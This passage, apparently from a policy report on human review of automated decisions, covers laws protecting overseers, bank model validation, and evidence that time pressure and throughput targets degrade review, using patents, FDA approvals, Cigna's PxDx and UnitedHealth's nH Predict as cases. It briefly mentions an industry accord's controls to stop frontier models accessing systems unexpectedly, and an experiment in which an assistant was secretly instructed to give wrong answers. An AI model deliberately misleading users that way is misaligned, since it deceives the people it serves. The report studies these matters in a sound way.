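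The penalties are also uncertain. Data protection authorities can fine breaches of Article 10 up to the maximum under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (€20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater). But this power covers only data protection matters, and a court might not regard the dismissal of an overseer as one. National law sets the penalties for other breaches.

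Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline, an overseer at a delivery app can't simply rely on Article 10 against her employer. The directive does not cover the caseworker at the benefits office in any country, because her office is not a labour platform.

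Data protection officers have had a similar guarantee since 2018. The GDPR requires public authorities and many companies to appoint one to advise them and monitor whether they comply. Under Article 38, the employer may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management. Germany goes further. An employer there may dismiss an officer it was required to appoint only for a serious reason, whether or not that reason concerns data protection. The EU's Court of Justice accepted such rules in the *Leistritz* case in 2022, provided that they do not keep an unsuitable officer in the post. The officer can tell the benefits office that its algorithm is unlawful, but the GDPR does not let her turn it off.

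Other laws protect people who report a problem rather than people who intervene in a decision. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It bars them from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when those employees report a danger or violation. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate.

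Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and tell them every month what it has done in response. Colleen Taylor, who repeatedly warned about Robodebt, had no such right to an answer. But SB 53 gives these rights only to employees with these safety duties, and it doesn't let them delay a launch. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

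The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers a much wider range of workers who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act. The Directive generally requires the organisation or authority that receives a report to give feedback within three months.

| Law | Who has protection | For doing what | Who must prove the reason for a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Staff who oversee a platform's automated decisions | Overseeing and overriding | Left to national law |
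| GDPR, Article 38 | Data protection officers | Advising and monitoring | Left to national law |
| SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage critical safety risks at large-scale AI developers | Reporting a danger or a breach | The employer, once the employee shows that her report contributed |
| Whistleblower Directive | Workers who report breaches of EU law | Reporting | The employer, once the worker shows that she reported and suffered harm |

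These protections reduce what a reviewer stands to lose from a mistaken override (c in the override formula) but do little to increase what they stand to lose from a wrong approval (d). A reviewer with excellent legal protection may therefore still have no reason to open the file.

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which became law on 30 September 2026, regulates what employers must do before acting on an automated system's output. It bars them from relying solely on such a system to fire or discipline a worker, according to the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). If the system was the primary evaluator, a person must review and corroborate the decision, according to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). The worker can also ask to see the data behind the decision.

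Corroboration is stricter than approval, because it suggests that the reviewer needs evidence besides the system's recommendation. If software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for low output, her supervisor might have to check whether a broken scanner lost half her scans. The supervisor still works for the company that wants the dismissal, but California's general whistleblower law may help him. It forbids employers to punish an employee for refusing to take part in breaking a statute, and signing without a review would arguably break the statute that requires corroboration.

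### Effective challenge in banks

Protecting people who object does not ensure that anyone looks for problems. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC addressed this in their SR 11-7 guidance, which asked banks to subject their financial models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed.

The supervisors named three conditions for this: incentives, competence and influence. They thought incentives would be stronger if the challengers were separate from the team that built the model, and if the bank's pay and culture supported them. Influence came from formal authority, standing within the bank and backing from senior management. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had the competence but not the influence. A skilled model validator whose bonus depends on approving models quickly would lack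 the incentive to challenge them.

SR 11-7 made banks responsible for motivating their reviewers, whereas many oversight policies leave motivation to the reviewer. It also combined internal and outside checks, because government examiners looked at how well a bank's own reviewers did their job.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, in a joint revision with the OCC and the FDIC. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on banks' models for detecting money laundering, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

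The new guidance keeps effective challenge but narrows its focus. *Decoding the New Supervisory Guidance for Model Risk Management*, by IBM Promontory, a consultancy that advises banks, says the guidance retains most of the old principles, gives less detail and concentrates challenge where it matters most. This could free validators from checking trivial spreadsheets, but it also gives a bank under cost pressure more room to decide that a model doesn't matter much.

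### The White House accord

The US government has relied on promises for the most advanced AI models. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the accord was voluntary but "morally binding" and might lead to federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

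The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce by then how it will introduce controls, including ones to keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

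These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask a company on 1 January who its auditor is. But the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still release several models before the first audit report.

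The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. A large accounting firm may care more about its reputation than a small pollution auditor does, but it would have more business to lose by offending one of six very rich clients. The task force could reduce this conflict of interest without new legislation if the companies agreed to pay into a common fund and let it choose the auditors. It could also ask a second auditor to repeat some of the first one's tests. Neither measure is among the commitments with deadlines.

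### Signatures, captured auditors and delay

Critics of outside enforcement argue that rules often produce paperwork instead of review. A supervisor in California could "corroborate" forty automated warnings in an afternoon just by signing them, and an inspector who later saw the signatures might not know that the warnings hadn't been reviewed. The old audit system in Gujarat had a similar problem. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement, so it gave them only a formal review. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits on the ground that the regulator never followed up on them.

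The experiment partly answers this criticism. False reports became much rarer under a package of reforms that included repeating a fifth of the readings. An inspector could similarly test a supervisor's signatures by re-examining a sample of the warnings and asking what evidence the supervisor had used. However, the experiment does not show how well such checks work without the other reforms. If a law requires signatures but funds no inspectors, supervisors will probably sign without properly reviewing the warnings.

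Auditors can also come to serve the companies they audit. Gujarat's old rules already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, so rotation alone does not prevent this. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is a good argument against letting companies choose their auditors, but a weaker one against auditing itself, because the auditors working under Gujarat's reformed rules came from the same trade as the others and were far more honest.

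A government body can be financially independent of the organisation it investigates and still fail if it sees only what the organisation shows it, as happened in the Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt.

The remaining objection is that strict rules slow down useful systems. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses Act that also covered hiring and promotion. According to HR Dive, he objected that it would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" without directly addressing misuse. Its sponsor returned with SB 947, which concentrates on discipline and dismissal, so narrowing the rule could meet at least part of the objection. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, though they relied on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. Nobody can make a comparable estimate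 for a month's delay to an advanced AI model. The delay might postpone a medical discovery or prevent a disaster.

Governments feel this pressure too. Newsday (2026) reported that President Trump postponed an order on AI oversight in 2026 because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead. The order he signed less than two weeks later lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, and IBM Promontory attributes the new US bank guidance partly to friction with the industry. An outside enforcer can hold a company to its rules when competitors are cutting corners, but a government that fears losing to another country has a similar reason to loosen those rules, and no higher regulator can fine it for doing so.

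## How much speed costs in judgment

All four views assume that a reviewer who has to hurry judges worse. A manager could reply that experienced staff learn which files need attention and can move quickly through the rest with little harm to their judgment. The US Patent and Trademark Office applies this reasoning in its rules, which give its most senior examiners about half as much time per application as junior ones.

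### Four reviewers and 400 cases

Suppose an office has four reviewers who each have six hours a day for casework, or 1,440 minutes in total. If 400 cases arrive a day, they have 3.6 minutes for each. If a full review takes 12 minutes, they can fully review 120 cases, or 30 per cent.

The office can add staff, but fully reviewing all 400 cases would take 4,800 minutes and require 14 reviewers instead of four. It can fully review a sample of 120 cases and let the other 280 outputs take effect unchecked. It can delay the cases it can't review, but the backlog would grow by 280 cases a day and reach 1,400 by the end of a five-day week. Or it can pretend to review every case by having the reviewers sign all 400 files and recording each signature as a review.

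Reviewers can also combine quick and full reviews. A 90-second look at all 400 cases would take 600 minutes and leave time for 70 full reviews. This works well if most errors are visible within 90 seconds, but badly if finding them takes a phone call to the claimant. Choosing cases at random is a weak use of scarce time. If 20 of the 400 outputs are wrong, a random sample of 120 will contain about six of them.

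New staff add to the budget, delays lead to complaints, and a sampling policy means admitting that most cases go unchecked. Pretending to check every case has no visible drawback until someone counts the errors, so a busy office can drift into it without any manager choosing it.

None of this arithmetic shows how much judgment suffers when 12 minutes become 3.6. Perhaps the last eight minutes add little.

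### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The best field evidence comes from patent examination. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman studied more than a million applications that about 9,000 US examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. An examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to see whether the invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who cannot give a reason to reject it must grant the patent.

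Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, but the time they are allowed depends on their grade and the field of the invention. For inventions in artificial intelligence, a junior examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, they get 19.7 and 10.2 hours. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. The patent office enforces these allowances through a quota that it checks every two weeks.

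Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners from one promotion to the next, so their result does not depend on lenient examiners being more likely to be promoted. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners are unlikely to be getting better inventions.

The examiners granted more patents after each promotion. At GS-14 the same person's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after allowing for years of experience. Across the whole sample, examiners granted 68 per cent of applications. As their hours fell, they also searched less for prior art and rejected fewer applications for obviousness. Those rejections take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

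Frakes and Wasserman tested whether examiners granted those extra patents correctly because they had learned to recognise a good invention quickly. They looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices follow similar standards but spend more on each application. After promotion left US examiners with less time, the inventions they approved were less likely to receive patents from the other two offices. This suggests that the extra patents were weaker than average, although it doesn't show which ones were invalid.

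The study also bears on whether experience makes up for having less time. Earlier research by Lemley and Sampat had found that longer-serving examiners granted more patents, which suggested that experience made them lenient, but it could not separate experience from promotion. The study separated the two and found that grant rates rose by about seven percentage points in an examiner's first few years, then declined, returning to a newcomer's level after 14 years. Long experience therefore seems to make examiners somewhat stricter, but grant rates still rose with each cut in hours.

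The last two promotions also let examiners sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval, which could by itself make them more generous. But grant rates rose at the lower promotions too, where the approval rules did not change.

The examiners erred toward granting patents because a rejection requires a written argument, while a grant requires almost no justification. At the benefits office, caseworkers don't have to justify accepting the system's recommendation. If they respond to lost time as patent examiners do, they will accept more recommendations and the override rate will fall, which will look like growing confidence in the system.

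### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Since the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees and, in return, promised to decide on their applications by set dates. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard deadline to ten months and kept a six-month deadline for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months by 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

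In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard examined whether the deadlines had made approved drugs less safe. They used approval times for all new types of drug that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Since 1993 the agency had approved 97 drugs in the two months before their deadlines. MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketing, reports that 14 per cent of these later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the 216 other drugs approved in that period.

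The FDA rejected the conclusion and was soon preparing a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*. The percentages are fragile because they represent only about 14 drugs in one group and six or seven in the other. If the researchers had put five of those 14 drugs in the wrong group, the corrected rates would be roughly 10 and 5 per cent, and the near-deadline drugs would have about twice the other group's rate of problems instead of nearly five times.

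Nobody assigned drugs to approval dates at random, either. A drug with ambiguous trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided as the deadline approaches and perhaps more likely to cause harm later. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the comparison group includes drugs that took even longer. Still, without random assignment, the study's evidence is only suggestive and much weaker than Frakes and Wasserman's evidence on patents.

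According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and colleagues argued that the agency could keep its speed without the added risk by relying more on staffing and less on deadlines. In the example of the four reviewers, this means hiring the other ten reviewers.

### Loan officers and pay by volume

Patent examiners lost time while their bonus scheme stayed the same. By contrast, *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) describes a controlled experiment in which a bank moved some loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made, hoping that they would look for new customers.

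The loan officers attracted new applicants and made 31 per cent more loans, and the average loan was 15 per cent larger. The default rate rose by 24 per cent. With these changes, a bank that had previously made 1,000 loans with 50 defaults would make 1,310 loans with about 81 defaults. In a 2014 version of the study, Agarwal and Ben-David put the increase in the default rate at 28 per cent and found that bad loans were more common at the end of the month, as one would expect if officers were trying to raise a monthly total.

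On paper, the loans looked no riskier than before. The officers had started giving more weight to hard information, such as the figures on an application, and seem to have neglected what they could learn by talking to the applicant. The bank's statistical model of defaults then lost its predictive power. It had apparently worked partly because officers were rejecting bad applicants for reasons its data didn't capture. An AI system that performs well while people review its outputs carefully could similarly get worse once those people start to hurry, even if nobody changes the system.

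However, the bank's scheme rewarded approvals, whereas a throughput target usually counts every finished file equally. The officers also had more applications to handle, so they may have had less time for each. Agarwal and Ben-David's results therefore combine the effects of the reward and the heavier workload.

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, came closer to isolating the effect of the reward by having commercial loan officers in an emerging market assess the same small-business loans under different pay schemes. A 2011 version by Cole and colleagues describes three types of scheme: one paid for every loan approved, another paid a modest reward for approved loans that performed well, and the third paid more for good loans but penalised the officer for defaults.

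Loan officers approved more loans when their pay depended on volume. They also rated the loans as less risky than officers paid for performance rated the same loans. This distortion appeared even among trained professionals with years of experience. Penalties and rewards for performance could encourage more careful lending, but their effect was weaker when the bank paid the reward later.

The officers' risk ratings also changed, which complicates the economists' picture of a reviewer. In the override formula, rewards affect only how sure she has to be before she acts, not p, her own estimate that the output is wrong. But a reviewer under a throughput target may stop doubting files she would otherwise have questioned, and can then give an auditor sincere reasons for approving them.

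### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, made Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, the best-known example of very fast review. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which the company will pay. Cigna's doctors then sign off on rejecting the mismatches. Internal documents showed that they denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

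The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time, or about 1.2 seconds each. At 12 minutes each, they would have taken 60,000 hours. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time. A colleague, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

Cost explains why Cigna did not hire more doctors. According to former executives, an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had therefore been paying many cheap claims without checking them. When it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A full medical review of each claim would have used up the savings. Cigna also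 estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so it would seldom learn which denials were wrong.

The investigation began with Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer eventually found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's mistake shows that more time does not guarantee a better decision, especially when the person reconsidering a case works for the same company.

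Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system, PxDx, speeds up payment of correctly coded claims and does not deny anyone care, because it operates only after patients have received treatment. Cigna later said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

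In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. Cigna also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is much simpler than a modern AI model, but the doctors had the same job as any reviewer of automated output.

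The company reasonably argues that checking whether a code is on a list doesn't require a patient's full file. But if the list decides the matter, the doctor's signature only makes the decision look like a medical judgment.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for denied benefits and every claim brought by three of the six plaintiffs. He let the other three argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in plan members' interests and had broken California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) notes that Cigna's own rules called for a human doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary.

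One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, and Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides asked the court for until March 2027 to finish their written arguments on whether the plaintiffs may represent everyone in their position. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. Cigna's documents could eventually show how long doctors spent on each claim, the central fact still in dispute. No public figures show how many of the denials were wrong.

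### AI advice under time pressure

Experiments can measure mistakes directly, because the researchers know the right answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this first on their own and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit.

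The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and reduced the damage that the time limit did when they worked alone. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. That is within the range of 6 to 11 per cent that earlier research had found in other branches of medicine.

Time pressure made these reversals worse but not more frequent, because hurried experts moved further towards the wrong advice. For example, if the true figure is 30 per cent and an expert first says 30, but the AI says 50, she might settle on 38 with plenty of time and 44 in a hurry. Both count as one reversal, but the second error is nearly twice as large.

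A standard measure of such movement, the weight of advice, divides the change in a person's estimate by the gap between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In the example, the shift towards the advice is 8/20 (0.4) without time pressure and 14/20 (0.7) with it. In earlier research, people typically moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, though general practitioners who used an AI tool to assess cancer risk moved about 54 per cent. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, but in both conditions gave it slightly less weight than their own first estimate.

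More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, which offers some support to managers who trust experience. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) also offers some support, though its participants judged tutoring decisions without time pressure. When the AI displayed a wrong label, experienced tutors answered wrongly 66 per cent of the time and lay participants 75.5 per cent. But both figures are high, and the tutors' advantage disappeared when the AI supplied only a written explanation.

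A much larger study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), used puzzles instead of professional work. Its three experiments gave 1,372 participants questions whose obvious answer is often wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, chosen at random. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, compared with working without the assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors.

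The second experiment added time pressure. A correct assistant prevented much of the harm of hurrying, so a good system is more valuable when people are rushed. A faulty assistant lowered people's accuracy with or without time pressure, so giving them more time does not remove the danger of a bad system.

Rosbach and colleagues cite two older experiments with conflicting results. People short of time relied more on automation in one from 2008 and less in another from 2022. The kind of task probably matters. If a person has to read and interpret advice before using it, ignoring it can be quicker than following it. At the benefits office, accepting the recommendation takes one click, so time pressure is more likely to increase the caseworker's reliance on it.

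Effort can have a similar effect without any deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Approval fatigue, which built up over a session in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, can also reduce attention without time pressure.

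### Less time or pay for speed

A throughput target gives a caseworker less time for each file and makes her manager think better of her for finishing more of them. In the multitask model, the incentive to finish more files would make her less careful even if she had plenty of time. The studies differ in which of these two pressures they can measure.

| Study | What changed | Reward for volume or speed? | Main result |
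|---|---|---|---|
| Frakes and Wasserman | Hours allowed per application | No new reward, but a stricter quota | Same examiners granted more patents |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Nearness of the deadline | No | More safety problems later, though the FDA disputes this |
| Agarwal and Ben-David | Pay, and probably workload | Yes | Default rate rose 24 per cent |
| Cole and colleagues | Pay, with the loans held constant | Yes | Officers approved more and saw less risk |
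| Rosbach and colleagues | Time limit | No | Larger errors after wrong AI advice, but no more of them |
| Shaw and Nave | Time limit in one experiment, pay for correct answers in another | No | Wrong AI advice lowered accuracy in both |

The experiments by Rosbach and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave most clearly isolate the effect of lost time, although nobody's career depended on the results. The patent study is more realistic but isolates that effect less well, because an examiner could exceed her time allowance for an application if she were willing to fall behind her quota. Frakes and Wasserman measured the effect of a stricter target under an unchanged bonus scheme. Cole and colleagues offer the best evidence on pay alone, but the reward they studied favoured one answer. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned how they had done.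 Their scores improved, but a faulty assistant still lowered them.

The right remedy depends on whether rewarding speed or lack of time causes most of the damage. If it is the reward, the manager can stop ranking caseworkers by files finished, which costs almost nothing. If it is lack of time, ending the ranking will change little while 400 files still arrive for four people, and the office will have to hire, review only a sample or accept a backlog. The patent and pathology results suggest that lost time does harm even without a bonus for speed, so changing only the incentives will probably not be enough.

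None of these studies varied both time limits and ranking among the same reviewers of AI output. An office could do this by planting known errors in files, then randomly assigning caseworkers to 3.6 or 12 minutes per file and, separately, to a weekly ranking or none. If caseworkers with 3.6 minutes missed nearly as many errors without the ranking as with it, the office would know it needed more staff.

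## What happens when overriding is penalised

A reviewer can follow the system even when she has enough time to judge a case, because her employer measures how far she departs from it. The best-known example is naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for US health insurers. Former employees say it set targets for staying close to a computer forecast and disciplined people who missed those targets. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, says the forecast is only a guide and doctors make the decisions. The records that could settle the dispute are the subject of a lawsuit.

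### What nH Predict forecast

naviHealth works for insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they keep more of it when members use less care. Recovery after a hospital stay is an obvious place to save. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, while 30 days of home visits cost about $1,907. A skilled nursing facility provides daily nursing or rehabilitation to people who are not ready to go home.

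naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. The company renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, as Becker's notes in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

Its forecasting tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in the facility, how much function she will regain, how much therapy she will have, how likely she is to return to hospital and what help she will need after discharge. According to *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed by patients and their families, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million.

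The Senate report describes one of these forecasts, for a patient who entered a facility in June 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. The tool projected 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth issued a denial of coverage on day 17. One case proves little, since a good forecast would often match the day a patient was ready to leave.

Care coordinators and medical directors handle the cases. The coordinators, who are usually nurses or therapists, follow patients through their stay and can approve more days but can't refuse them. A coordinator who is unsure whether Medicare's rules still cover a stay refers the case to a medical director, a doctor who can end coverage. Approving a stay well beyond the forecast is the closest thing to an override in this system, and the coordinator is the first person who can do it.

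### From 3 per cent to 1 per cent

In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported on internal documents showing that in 2022 managers told coordinators to keep nursing-facility stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 the managers narrowed the target to 1 per cent.

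For the patient with a forecast of 16.6 days, 3 per cent is about 12 hours and 1 per cent is about four hours. No clinician can plan a discharge that precisely, so the target makes more sense as an average over many patients. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each with a forecast of 17 days, or 340 days in total. She has about ten extra days with a 3 per cent margin and about three and a half with a 1 per cent margin. If one patient gets an infection and needs another week, she can stay within the 3 per cent margin but will exceed the 1 per cent margin unless other patients leave earlier than forecast.

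Under such a target, an extension that the patient plainly needed counts against the coordinator as much as an unnecessary one. She can therefore protect herself only by using her discretion less often or by shortening another patient's stay to compensate.

Former employees told STAT that people who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said that naviHealth had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on her paperwork. Her case therefore can't show that she would have been fired for missing the target alone. But other coordinators who heard about her dismissal would have had good reason to try to meet the target.

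Some staff objected. In an earlier STAT article, from July 2023, Ross and Herman described disagreement inside the company after the takeover. The target still became stricter. Complaints had a similar outcome in Robodebt, where staff could raise concerns but the people who received them were committed to the savings.

### UnitedHealth's defence

UnitedHealth told STAT that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and serves as a guide to the help a patient may need in the facility and at home. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says the forecast helps coordinators prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. It says that only medical directors refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company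 also offered to produce documents showing that these doctors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

If this is accurate, patients have real protection, because a doctor with no stake in the forecast examines each case before coverage ends. UnitedHealth argues that the coordinators' performance measures are therefore irrelevant to whether doctors relied on the tool.

The argument leaves out how cases reach the doctors. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, though they choose the final date themselves. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the patient to a medical director. A coordinator who is close to missing her target has a reason to schedule the review near the forecast date and to refer a doubtful case she might otherwise have approved.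 The forecast can therefore help put a patient at risk of denial even if the doctor never looks at it.

naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and about 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 coordinators for each doctor, so coordinators must be making most of the final decisions to continue care. The harm their incentives could do depends on how often the doctors approve the stays that coordinators refer to them, and UnitedHealth has not published that figure.

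### The Lokken lawsuit

The estate of Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man with a UnitedHealthcare plan, is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny benefits, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecast. Their complaint cites STAT for both the 1 per cent target and the discipline, so it adds no independent evidence on either point.

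The complaint's most widely repeated claim is that UnitedHealth knows the tool has a "90% error rate". The complaint appears to derive this figure from appeals, alleging, "upon information and belief", that patients who challenge a denial win more than 90 per cent of the time. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes a social media post that still presented the figure as breaking news almost three years after the case began.

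A high success rate on appeal would not show how often the forecasts were wrong, or even how often the denials were. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 stays, 100 patients appeal, and 90 of them win. Those appeals identify only 90 wrong decisions out of 1,000. The 900 patients who didn't appeal may have had weak cases, or may have been too ill to fight, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent. The complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed just under 10 per cent of refused requests for advance approval in 2022, according to the Senate report.

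In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs argue that the company had broken its contract with members, since its plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The main question left is therefore who made the decisions, which is narrower than whether the company put improper pressure on its staff.

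Evidence about pressure may still come out. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The magistrate judge reasoned that changes in incentives and discipline after the company adopted nH Predict bear directly on the claims. She also ordered the company to produce its internal AI Review Board's documents about the tool, but not the source code.

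UnitedHealth told the court that personnel files do not include managers' notes, so these records may omit informal reprimands. A coordinator who changed her behaviour after her manager spoke to her informally would then look, in her file, like someone who had never needed correcting.

Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent the whole group, and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides were also arguing over whether UnitedHealth could invoke a late defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs object that the company could have raised it years earlier. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict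 took the place of doctors' judgment.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
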